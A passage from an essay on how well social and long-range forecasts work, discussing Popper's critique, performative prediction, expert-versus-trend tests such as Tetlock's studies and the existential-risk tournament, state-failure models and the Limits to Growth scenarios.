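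Masrani uses the distinction to argue against longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future should be a leading moral priority. He was answering Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had raised several objections to Popper. Daniel pointed out that future technology and politics will affect the climate in 2100 and are unpredictable in Popper's sense, yet hardly anyone concludes that we should do nothing about climate change. He thought that forecasting the dangers of advanced AI was harder than forecasting warming but was the same kind of task, since both involve predicting what will happen if a trend continues.

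Masrani replied that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, such as those that govern how carbon dioxide traps heat and how much water vapour warm air can hold, whereas forecasts about AI rest on trends, which can stop.

Masrani is right that carbon dioxide will still trap heat in 2100. But the temperature that year also depends on how much of it people emit, which no physical law determines. A climate forecast therefore combines laws with assumptions about trends. In his appendix, Masrani also dismisses many climate predictions eighty or a hundred years ahead as basically meaningless, which further weakens the contrast he draws between the two.

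The difference looks more like one of degree, as Daniel said. In *Physical eschatology*, a talk on the far future of the universe, Sandberg (2020) attributes astronomers' success to the fairly low complexity of what they study, the lack of outside disturbance and the strength of their theories. Human societies are complex, exposed to outside disturbance and covered by weak theories, though these problems are much smaller for some quantities, such as the size of an adult population, than for others.

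Daniel's comparison has a weakness too. One of his examples is that if Moore's law continues (the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years), computing power equal to a human brain's will cost a certain amount by a certain date. Once someone has settled how much computing a brain does, the rest is arithmetic. Nearly all the uncertainty about the future is about whether Moore's law will continue, so a forecaster who doesn't say how likely that is has said little about what will happen.

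### What can be known about future discoveries

We can't know today what we shall know only tomorrow, but Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true by definition, because "future knowledge" here means what people will know later and don't know now. A teacher could just as correctly tell a class that they can't answer questions whose answers they don't know, but this would not show that the exam contains any such questions.

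A Mises Wire article accepts that people in a hundred years will know a great deal that nobody now expects. The reason to believe this is that it has always happened before. So one of Popper's main premises, as applied to the actual future, rests on extending a very well-supported trend, although Popper wanted a logical proof.

People also foresee some inventions in outline, as when some predicted television around 1900 without knowing how to build one. MacIntyre answers such examples well by pointing out that the wheel argument applies only to radically new concepts. Anyone who understands birds and machines can combine the two ideas and imagine a flying machine, but no one could have arrived at quantum mechanics by combining ideas available in 1850.

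MacIntyre also makes a weaker argument from mathematics. The logician Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre infers that no computer program could pick out even some of the theorems that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. But Church's result only rules out a procedure that works for all statements. A program could find some theorems by checking every possible proof below a certain length, although this would take impractically long.

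Forecasters can often predict the effects of a discovery without knowing what the discovery will be. The price of solar modules roughly followed its trend for decades, even though each fall depended on engineers discovering things nobody had known. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, so someone can estimate how many of the next hundred will succeed without knowing which. MacIntyre himself says that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely.

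McDonough gives antibiotics as an example of an unforeseeable discovery that greatly changed history. But in England, deaths from tuberculosis had been falling since the mid-nineteenth century, and most of the decline came before the first effective drug in the 1940s. A forecaster in 1900 who extended this trend would have correctly predicted that deaths would keep falling, without knowing anything about antibiotics.

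This works when an outcome depends on many minor discoveries, but fails when one discovery matters a great deal. German chemists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and less than seven years later the United States destroyed two cities with it. A forecaster in 1935 could have estimated the number of physics papers published over the next decade, but that estimate would not have helped her predict how the war in the Pacific would end.

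Some limits on the future hold whatever anyone discovers. No more people can turn 88 in 2100 than were born in 2012. Depending on medicine and disasters, the actual number could be anywhere from zero to that limit. Von Foerster's warning also relied on such a limit, because no invention could have let population follow his curve to infinity. These limits are often too loose to help with planning, but they refute the idea that unpredictable knowledge makes everything about the future unpredictable.

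McDonough finds another gap in the argument. Popper's first premise is about human knowledge in general, but his second is about scientific knowledge. McDonough thinks the argument therefore refutes Marx, who claimed to have a science of history, but not Spengler, who relied on an intuitive feeling for how cultures live and die. That may be logically correct, but it doesn't help a forecaster much, because intuition can mislead, as it did when Spengler concluded that the age of great mathematicians was over.

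### Choices, rivals and luck

MacIntyre thought that radically new concepts were only one of four sources of unpredictability in human life.

Another argument is that people can't predict choices they have not yet made. An observer might predict some of my choices even if I can't, but she can't predict all of them, because some will be affected by choices she has not yet made herself.

Each player in a conflict also wants to predict the others while staying unpredictable. Spreading false information is a good way to stay unpredictable, and it misleads outside forecasters as well. MacIntyre describes a 1968 computer simulation of the Vietnam War that relied on official American figures, such as the number of Vietcong defectors, which the military had falsified. The Tet offensive then proved its predictions wrong. Its builders considered how to include the causes of the offensive in future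 models, but MacIntyre thought they had overlooked a more basic problem, which is that no complete list of the relevant factors exists before a war. A moderately good player can win a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg for the Confederates because the player knows which units will fight and where, whereas General Lee did not even know that there was going to be a Battle of Gettysburg.

The last source of unpredictability is chance. William III of England died in 1702 after his horse stumbled on a molehill, an accident no political theory could account for. But this example also suggests why chance may matter less in forecasting large events. William had been preparing for war with France, and his successor, Anne, declared it about two months after he died, so the accident apparently changed who ruled England but not whether it fought.

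MacIntyre thought that much of social life was predictable. People get up, eat and work at regular times because they need to coordinate with others. Statistical patterns hold even when nobody knows their cause. Disease, weather and hunger set natural limits, and some social causes also have dependable effects, as class did on education in nineteenth- and twentieth-century Britain. He thought that the best generalizations about society hold "characteristically and for the most part", with exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Forecasters can use such generalizations to estimate probabilities, but not to predict with certainty.

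### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast is new knowledge that people may act on. It is reflexive if publishing it changes the chance that it comes true. In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to make it true. If enough customers hear that a sound bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and the bank will fail. A self-defeating forecast leads people to make it false. When a traffic service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

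The same forecast can help both to prevent and to bring about what it predicts. McDonough says that Marx, by explaining what would cause the revolution, gave capitalists a handbook for preventing it. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced sickness insurance and old-age pensions in the 1880s partly to draw workers away from socialism. But Marx's forecast also encouraged his followers, and Jordan argues that the belief that history was on their side strongly motivated them to act. This could matter because, in Kuran's threshold model, people are more willing to join a revolt when they expect others to join. It is hard to say which effect was larger in any given country.

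The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible. He thought any forecast with enough authority would change what businesses and consumers did, and so turn out wrong (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

A published forecast can be accurate even if people react to it. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954), which studied prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon from the same year, which studied how published polls affect elections, showed that a forecaster who knows how people will react could allow for the reaction in advance.

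Suppose a town has a bridge and a tunnel, and a radio station announces each morning what share of drivers will take the bridge. If it says nothing, drivers expect a clear bridge and 80 percent take it. The more traffic the station announces, the more drivers go to the tunnel. If it announces a share *p*, the share that actually takes the bridge is

*R*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.5*p*

The station's forecast of 0.8 would be correct if the station kept it private. If the station announces 0.8, only 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 of the drivers take the bridge, and the forecast is badly wrong. But the station can look for a forecast that stays correct after drivers hear it. Setting *p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p* gives 1.5*p* = 0.8, so *p* is about 0.533, and if the station announces 53.3 percent, about 53.3 percent of drivers take the bridge.

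The 1954 proof shows that such a number exists for any reaction without jumps, as long as the forecast and the outcome both lie between fixed limits, here 0 and 1. The outcome can't be lower than the forecast if the station announces 0, or higher than the forecast if it announces 1. Because the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the two must be equal at some point. With several variables, the proof needs a theorem from topology, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but the idea is much the same.

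### What the proof requires

The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but to calculate it, the forecaster has to know *R*. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, which forecasters may never know. If only half of the drivers believe the radio and the rest behave as if they had heard nothing, the reaction becomes 0.8 − 0.25*p*, and the correct forecast is 64 percent.

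The table gives the share of drivers who take the bridge. In its last column, drivers react only to whether the announced share is above half. If it is, 30 percent take the bridge; otherwise, 70 percent do.

| Announced | Everyone believes it | Half believe it | Reaction jumps at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| 64% | 48% | 64% | 30% |
| 53.3% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 30% |
| 50% | 55% | 67.5% | 70% |
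| 40% | 60% | 70% | 70% |

No single announcement comes true in the last column, because the reaction jumps past the point where the announcement and the outcome would be equal. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics think that real reactions are so rarely smooth that the 1954 result hardly ever applies. That seems too strong for large groups, whose members usually react at different thresholds, so that the group's total reaction is smoother. But forecasters should expect jumps when people watch one another closely, as in a bank run or a revolution.

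Sometimes even the direction of the reaction is uncertain. Simon considered voters who move towards the leader in a poll and voters who move towards the underdog. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* says researchers still dispute which is normal.

The opposite difficulty arises when people copy what they expect others to do, because several forecasts can then come true. For example, a bank will stay safe or fail depending on which of the two everyone expects. In such cases, a forecaster's reputation matters more than their understanding of banks. Palacio-Vera shows that a forecaster whom people fully believe can make a correct public forecast even when no correct private one was possible.

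Correct public forecasts may also be less common than the simple model suggests. In *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), the economist J. S. Jordan used a more realistic model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow range of data.

### Learning the reaction by trial

In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and three colleagues returned to the problem in machine learning, calling it performative prediction. They studied what eventually happens when companies keep retraining a model on new data, including data that earlier versions of the model influenced.

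The radio station can do something similar by announcing each morning the share it saw the day before. If it first announces 80 percent, it sees 40, then 60, 50 and 55, approaching 53.3 without knowing the formula. Each error is half the size of the one before. Perdomo and his colleagues proved that, for suitable measures of error, retraining a forecast on the latest data converges in this way as long as the data respond weakly enough to the forecasts. If the share on the bridge were instead 100 percent minus the announcement, the station would alternate between 80 and 20 forever, although a forecast of 50 would have been correct.

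*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) went further, showing that a forecaster can learn to make calibrated forecasts even if the reaction is unknown and has jumps, by choosing forecasts partly at random. In the table's last column, the station could toss a coin each morning and announce either 50 percent or 50.1 percent. On half the days 70 percent of drivers would take the bridge, and on the other half 30 percent would, so the average outcome of 50 percent would almost exactly match the average forecast. The forecasts would pass any calibration test that treats nearly equal announcements alike, but they would be useless to a commuter who wanted to know how busy the bridge would be that day.

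Perdomo makes the same criticism of his own result. Forecasts that influence people can be perfectly calibrated while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose a school gives teaching time to the pupils it expects to pass, and this makes each pupil's chance of passing match the school's prediction. If it predicts 50 percent for everyone, half of them pass, and its average Brier score is 0.25. If it predicts 100 percent for everyone, they all pass and the score is 0. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but most parents would prefer the second.

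This gives forecasters two ways to be accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call them learning, which means fitting the world as it is, and steering, which means changing the world until it is easier to predict. The accuracy of a 1973 formula for pricing stock options may have come from both. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, who found that the formula "made itself true" as traders began to use it. After the stock market crash of 1987, prices moved away from the formula again. A forecaster's good record may therefore show that people are acting on the forecasts, and the accuracy can disappear when they stop.

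These methods help least with long-run forecasts. Their guarantees depend on observing many reactions to many forecasts under stable conditions, and the error in Perdomo's method shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. A radio station gets a new trial every morning, but someone who publishes a forecast for 2100 gets only one and will probably die before the result is known.

### What a forecaster can still say

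Popper's argument is strongest against its intended target, forecasts of a definite and inevitable future. It gives good reason to reject Marx's sequence of stages, or any detailed account of life in 2200 presented as science. But in *Popper vs macrohistory* (2021), a lecture to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg argued that the critique goes too far, and that researchers can study large-scale history and the long-run future in ways that evidence could refute. Turchin's 2017 forecast of political violence could be tested in this way, and it partly failed by his own standard.

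Popper's argument does not rule out every population forecast. A calculation of how fast generations will shrink at a given birth rate is a conditional forecast, which Popper allowed, and it can remain correct after almost any discovery. The UN's estimate of an 80 percent chance that world population will peak this century is a claim about the actual future, but the forecaster can make it without knowing what people will discover, because the other 20 percent can include discoveries she has never thought of. She might still have chosen the wrong number, but that would be an error of judgement, and no proof shows that the error was unavoidable.

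Popper's argument gives forecasters a reason to allow more for surprises the further ahead they look, since every extra year is another chance for a discovery that ends the trend they are extrapolating. They can't work out how large that chance is from logic alone. For that they need a record of how often similar trends have broken in the past, and of how well forecasters did in those cases.

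## How experts and simple trends have compared in tests

The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted many social trends at once, giving researchers a rare chance to test whether social scientists can forecast better than a simple trend when the trend breaks. In spring 2020, Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, started recruiting social scientists to try. Unlike most of the old forecasts Muehlhauser reviewed, theirs were precise, and the organizers compared them with baselines.

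### Social scientists in the pandemic

Each team received monthly American figures from January 2017 to March 2020 and chose which of 12 quantities to forecast for the year starting in May 2020. In this first round, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts. In a second round in November 2020, 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts for the remaining six months, using data up to September. The organizers chose subjects that existing theories linked to disease or isolation, so theorists had a fair chance.

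*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) compared these forecasts with three naive methods: the historical mean, a random walk and a straight line fitted to a stretch of past data. In the first round, it also compared the social scientists' forecasts with those of 802 members of the public who saw the same figures.

The table gives the scientists' average error in the first round, divided by the typical month-to-month change before the pandemic. An error of 3 means forecasts missed by three times that change. "Explicit" bias is what people report about themselves, and "implicit" bias comes from a reaction-time test. The measures of emotion and life satisfaction come from Twitter posts.

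| Subject | Error | Clearly beat the public | Beat all three naive methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit gender–career bias | 1.04 | Yes | First round |
| Positive emotion | 1.22 | No | Neither round |
| Implicit gender–career bias | 1.37 | Yes | Second round |
| Political polarization | 1.92 | Yes | Neither round |
| Implicit bias against Asian Americans | 2.19 | No | Second round |
| Support for Democrats | 3.05 | No | Neither round |
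| Explicit bias against Asian Americans | 3.41 | No | Second round |
| Life satisfaction | 3.69 | Yes | Neither round |
| Negative emotion | 3.75 | No | Neither round |
| Explicit bias against African Americans | 4.68 | No | Second round |
| Support for Republicans | 5.30 | No | Neither round |
| Implicit bias against African Americans | 5.92 | No | Second round |

The errors look worse than they are because they are measured against changes over a single month, while the forecasts reach up to a year ahead. If a series were a random walk, even the best possible forecast would have an average error of about 2.4 on this measure over twelve months. The comparisons with the public and the naive methods are fairer, and the scientists did poorly on those too. Overall, they were no more accurate than the public, and life satisfaction was the only subject with substantial statistical evidence of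 a difference.

Nobody could have known beforehand which of the three naive methods would do best, so beating all three is a demanding test. The scientists beat the average of the three in three subjects in the first round and seven in the second. But even when the organizers looked only at the five best forecasts in each subject, a simple linear regression had a smaller error about half the time.

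In the second round, scientists beat every naive method on five subjects, all of which concerned racial or gender bias. Racial attitudes had shifted after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020. By November the teams had seen some of this shift, while the historical mean still mostly reflected earlier years. This probably explains part of the scientists' advantage. On polarization, the scientists' average error was about twice that of the regression.

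### Which teams did better

About half of the teams modelled the data, and most of the others relied on theory or intuition alone. Forecasts from theory or intuition were no more accurate than the public's in the first round, while those that used past data were modestly better. Ignoring the data did not improve accuracy in any subject.

Teams also did better if they used simpler statistical models, had members from several disciplines, or included someone who had published on the subject or entered a forecasting tournament before. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and taking the course of the pandemic into account did not significantly help. All these traits and strategies together explained only about 4 percent of the variation in accuracy left after accounting for differences between subjects.

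If knowledge of society can improve on forecasts made from trends alone, it should help teams that combine theory with data. But only about 7 percent of first-round forecasts combined the two, too few to tell us much.

Forecasts normally get worse as they look further ahead, but in the first round the average error fell from 3.16 over the first six months to 2.59 over the last six. Most teams had started from the last few values before the pandemic. Many series then jumped and later drifted back as life returned closer to normal, which made the forecasts more accurate. Checking only the last six months would have made the forecasters look better, though they had foreseen neither the jump nor the recovery.

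New data did help. For the six months from November 2020, teams that entered both rounds had an average error of 2.54 in their May forecasts and 1.99 in their autumn ones. But teams that revised an earlier forecast did no better than newcomers, so experience of the first round seems not to have helped.

The organizers suggest several reasons for the poor results. Psychologists mostly study individuals in laboratories, where they tend to overestimate effects that may be small or absent in a whole society. Their training also emphasizes explaining over predicting. According to the university's *Q&A: Using social science to forecast societal change* (2023), one researcher told a major conference that their theory had "predicted everything in the pandemic". The organizers also think it may be unreasonable to expect theories from a fairly stable era to work in a once-in-a-century crisis. Social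 scientists might do better in normal times, they suggest, but that would not help anyone who wants to rely on theory when trends fail.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

In the research behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock compared political experts with simple baselines. Specialists forecasting one to five years ahead struggled to beat experts from other fields. They also struggled to beat forecasts of leadership changes, policy changes and economic indicators that simply assumed past rates would continue. The common claim that he found experts no better than chimpanzees throwing darts is wrong.

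In 1988 and 1997, he also asked small groups of forecasters about much longer periods. They gave the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether countries' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), after the last 25-year period had ended in 2022.

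The researchers deliberately chose quantities that change slowly, and wanted questions where between 5 and 25 percent of cases would change over 25 years. Nobody could be expected to name the American president 25 years ahead, so asking that would make long-run forecasting look hopeless. They also left out countries with no plausible route to a nuclear bomb or a border dispute, because it takes no skill to see that Iceland, for example, is unlikely to build a bomb.

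The table shows Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 1. The "no change" baseline gives every event a probability of zero. The frequency baseline gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Question | No change | Frequency | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
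| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The scores get worse with time partly because more countries change in 25 years than in five, which makes the baselines worse too. The proliferation specialists' error was lower than the frequency baseline's by about two thirds at 10 years and by about half at 25. On borders, the forecasters' error was lower by about a third at 10 years and by only about an eighth at 25, and specialists did no better than generalists.

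Specialists in nuclear proliferation were better than generalists at telling which countries would go nuclear. They gave an average probability of 72 percent to countries that did so within 25 years and 9 percent to countries that did not, while generalists gave 52 and 13 percent. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a forecaster could achieve most of this accuracy by asking whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at stake, and whether reassurance or outside pressure could make it stop. Scientists also understand how to build a bomb much better than anyone understands why states break up. This fits Norton's view that a good induction depends on facts about the subject.

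Specialists in proliferation also came closest to handling cumulative risk correctly. If a country has a 10 percent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10 percent or more gave a 25-year forecast lower than this formula implies.

This is the best evidence that anyone has skill at forecasting politics 25 years ahead, but it rests on very few cases. The difference between specialists and generalists is highly statistically significant across 126 scores, one for each combination of country, starting year and horizon. But the scores are not independent, because a country that tests a bomb within 5 years has also done so within 10 and 25. Only 10 of the 126 outcomes were positive, and they all came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, with Pakistan accounting for five. There were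 four specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country.

The researchers also extended their fitted curves beyond 25 years. They project that just after year 50, border forecasts will become no better than saying 50 percent every time, while proliferation specialists will still beat that baseline after a century. These projections rest on only three horizons, and 50 percent is a very poor forecast of a rare event, so this baseline is easy to beat. The researchers describe the study as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

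### Predicting state failure

The Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers funded by the CIA, ran a more extensive set of tests. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) tried to predict civil wars, collapses of democracy and other breakdowns of government two years ahead. Jack Goldstone, the lead researcher, also developed structural-demographic theory.

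They found 141 such episodes between 1955 and 2003 and had usable data for 117. They matched each of these with three stable countries from the same region and year, then looked for the conditions that best separated the two groups. They needed only four variables, of which the most powerful was the type of government, followed by infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and official discrimination against a minority. The most dangerous type of government was a partial democracy with bitterly opposed factions. Its odds of breakdown were more than 30 times those of a full autocracy, other things being equal. The model correctly classified about 80 percent of both the unstable and the stable cases.

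Theory contributed to this result, because the researchers took the idea that divided elites matter most from the study of revolutions. But measures drawn from many other theories, including inequality, urbanization, public debt and demographics, did not improve the forecasts. Several of these resemble inputs to Turchin's Ψ, though the task force mostly tested them separately instead of multiplying them together.

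The researchers then used the model as an analyst could have from 1995 to 2004, each year fitting it to earlier data and ranking the world's stable countries by risk.

| | Became unstable | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk fifth | 18 | 233 |
| Everyone else | 3 | 992 |

Each entry is one country in one year. Predicting stability every time would have been right in 98 percent of cases, compared with 81 percent for the model, but would have missed all 21 breakdowns. The model was useful for ranking countries by risk. In the highest-risk fifth, 7 percent of entries were followed by a breakdown, compared with 0.3 percent of the rest. A government deciding where to send diplomats could use that ranking, even though 13 out of 14 warnings were false alarms.

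The test was not entirely fair, because the researchers had chosen the four variables using data that ran to 2003. Only four of the 21 breakdowns were outside the data they had used to build the model, and the model placed three of those four in the highest-risk fifth.

When the model predicted four years ahead instead of two, its accuracy fell only to 75 percent. Of the countries that entered the highest-risk tenth, almost half had a breakdown within five years and nearly 70 percent within ten. These estimates fit the test period, in which 14 breakdowns among the 125 or so highest-ranked entries come to about 11 percent a year. At a constant 11 percent a year, 44 percent of countries would have a breakdown within five years and 69 percent within ten.

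Later results were worse. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the model over other periods and found that its accuracy had peaked in 1995–2004, the period Goldstone's team had used for their test. It did relatively poorly in more recent years, only partly because of the Arab uprisings of 2011. Two other models of conflict and protest had similar problems. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. If they are right, the model's good result over one decade gave little warning of such a change.

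### Forecasting wars in 2025 and 2026

Conflict forecasters now have stricter tests. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) invited teams to forecast deaths in armed conflict in every country for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), one of the entries, describes how teams had to submit their forecasts by the end of June 2024 and the organizers stored them until the results came in.

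Teams assigned probabilities to a range of possible death counts instead of predicting a single number. One of the scoring rules, the continuous ranked probability score, extends Brier's idea to such forecasts. For each possible count, it squares the error in the forecast probability that deaths will be no higher than that count, then adds up the results. A team that predicts a small chance of a massacre therefore gets some credit if one happens.

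The organizers knew that one year of wars would provide little evidence and that scores would vary a good deal over time, so *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) also asked for forecasts of each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data available before that year. These backtests are less convincing than forecasts of the future because the teams already knew how the wars had gone.

In 2026 the leading conflict forecasts still looked a lot like the recent past. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which calls VIEWS the best open-source benchmark, examined the VIEWS map of expected deaths along the Kenya-Somalia border in the first half of 2023. It closely resembled a slightly blurred map of the previous year's deaths. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 map squares, and a rival model called ShapeFinder predicted that many in 8. The actual number of such squares was 7. This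 is a single example, and a model could get the number of squares nearly right but choose the wrong ones. But a forecast that mostly repeats last year's violence will be least useful where a war is about to begin.

### Experts and superforecasters on existential risk

Tetlock and others tried to find out whether skill at short-range forecasting could help with much longer forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on their tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) and 89 experts. They forecast threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, some as far ahead as 2100.

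*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than the other participants, especially about AI in the long run. Participants had four months and a financial or reputational incentive to share their best arguments, yet neither group changed the other's mind much. The researchers suspect that people look harder for evidence on their own side when the result is unlikely to embarrass them.

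By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average probabilities they assigned to what happened. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

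| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts expected more change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 320,000 tonnes and the experts' 600,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts may have done better on AI because they expected more of every technology, rather than because they are better at seeing rapid change coming.

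Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat either "no change" or a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate and may have been slightly better than "no change", but there was no sign that it beat the extrapolation.

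According to the Forecasting Research Institute, part of the explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. A simple rule is hard to beat on such questions, but its success there is little evidence of how well it would do if the trends changed.

People's accuracy on the short-run questions also had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-run risks, so comparing track records cannot yet settle the disagreement about AI. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

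### How one event could change the results

Apart from Tetlock's 25-year study and a few estimates from the state-failure model, these tests cover forecasts of less than ten years. They also include few large regime changes. The pandemic was one, but it affected all 12 of the Forecasting Collaborative's series in the same country at the same time, so the results are closer to one observation than to twelve.

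Tetlock's forecasters also estimated the chance of nuclear war, and their scores show that a good record can depend on a single event not happening. In 1997, the proliferation specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5 percent, and the generalists put it at 13 percent. No one did, so the specialists have the better score, averaging 0.01 over the 10- and 25-year questions, compared with 0.06 for the generalists (lower is better). If there had been a nuclear war by 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73. A "no change" forecast would have scored 1, the worst possible.

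We can't tell from one run of history whether the specialists judged the danger better or were lucky. The specialists put the probability of nuclear war by 2097 at 40 percent and the generalists put it at 42 percent, so knowing which group did better over the first 25 years hardly changes the forecast for the century.

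## What a better method would need

A better method would need to match the accuracy of simple trend extrapolation in quiet times and be more useful in turbulent ones. Simple trends have matched or beaten experts in most tests, but they miss turning points. The theories that might predict turning points are vague about timing or rest on only a few cases. Researchers have built versions of most of the parts a better method would need, but none works well yet.

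### Trends with their causes

Von Foerster's curve left out the birth rate, so it could not have shown that growth was about to slow. A forecaster who extends a trend should therefore say what keeps it going and what would end it. The most ambitious attempt to do this for the whole world is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote for the Club of Rome, a private group concerned with humanity's future.

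The computer model World3 has five connected parts: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) explain in *Recalibration of limits to growth* that two loops drive growth in the model. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and more factories produce more output to invest in further factories. Other parts of the model limit growth. Farmland runs out, and as the best ores and oilfields run down, industry has to put more of its capital into extraction and has less to invest elsewhere. Industrial output then falls, farms get less investment, food runs short and death rates rise.

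The book presented 12 scenarios for 1900 to 2100. In the "standard run", growth continues until resource depletion causes a collapse. Doubling the initial resources delays the collapse and changes its main cause to pollution. Very generous assumptions about technology put off the decline until near the end of the century. The model avoids a collapse only when people hold population and industrial production steady.

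Doubling the stock of a resource adds relatively little time before it runs out, because use of it is growing. A stock that would last 250 years at today's rate of use lasts about 72 years if use grows by 3 percent a year, and a stock twice as large lasts about 94 years.

In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus attacked World3's predecessor as "measurement without data", because its author had not estimated its relationships from real figures. Other economists objected that scarcity raises prices, and that high prices lead people to use less of a resource, look for more of it and invent substitutes. If they are right, World3 has the same fault as von Foerster's curve, since it leaves out one of the main ways people respond. Nebel and colleagues reply that extraction technology has improved less than the early critics expected.

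The MIT researchers said that their scenarios were not predictions, though Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, describes them as having predicted a decline unless humanity changed course. Graham Turner compared the scenarios with what had happened since, in 2008 and again in 2012, and both times found that the standard run fitted best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used a later version of the model and found that the scenarios with doubled resources and with generous technology fitted best. Nebel and colleagues then found that the standard run fitted slightly better than the doubled-resources scenario, with a total error of 0.33 against 0.35 on their measure.

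After fifty years, the data still can't distinguish a collapse caused by depletion from one caused by pollution, or either of them from decades of further growth, because the scenarios differ too little before growth stops. These comparisons also test the scenarios only against one another, not against a baseline. World3 fits population better than any other variable, but a straight line would also fit it well, because the world has added roughly 80 million people a year since 1970.

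A model can fit past data better while its account of the causes gets worse. Nebel and colleagues also let a computer adjust up to 35 of the model's parameters to fit eight sets of data. This cut the total error by 18 percent, but the error for human welfare doubled. Some of the new values make no sense. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose to 102 percent, and the delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116.

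The adjusted model produces a collapse between 2024 and 2030. As early evidence, the researchers cite a fall in human welfare after 2019 and a rise in the death rate in 2020. The pandemic explains both, and the United Nations' index of human development has since passed its previous peak. The researchers also warn that the model's relationships hold only while growth continues, since people would reorganize their economies during a collapse. The warning is sensible, but it means World3 becomes unreliable at the same point as a fitted curve.

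A simpler model is easier to check. The biologist Christopher Bystroff thought World3 had too many parameters, so he built a model in which technology and humanity's ecological footprint together determine population. In *Welcome to Peak Population*, Bystroff (2026) says the model puts the population peak "right about now", though he allows that growth might continue for another ten or twenty years. Births still exceed deaths by about 70 million a year, so the population is still growing.

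World3's successors may do better by modeling less of the world. Someone extending METR's trend in AI task lengths, for example, could state how fast the forecast assumes computing budgets will keep growing, and the growth rate below which she would abandon the forecast. She could do this without modeling the whole economy, and other people could see when growth had fallen below that rate.

### A probability for regime change

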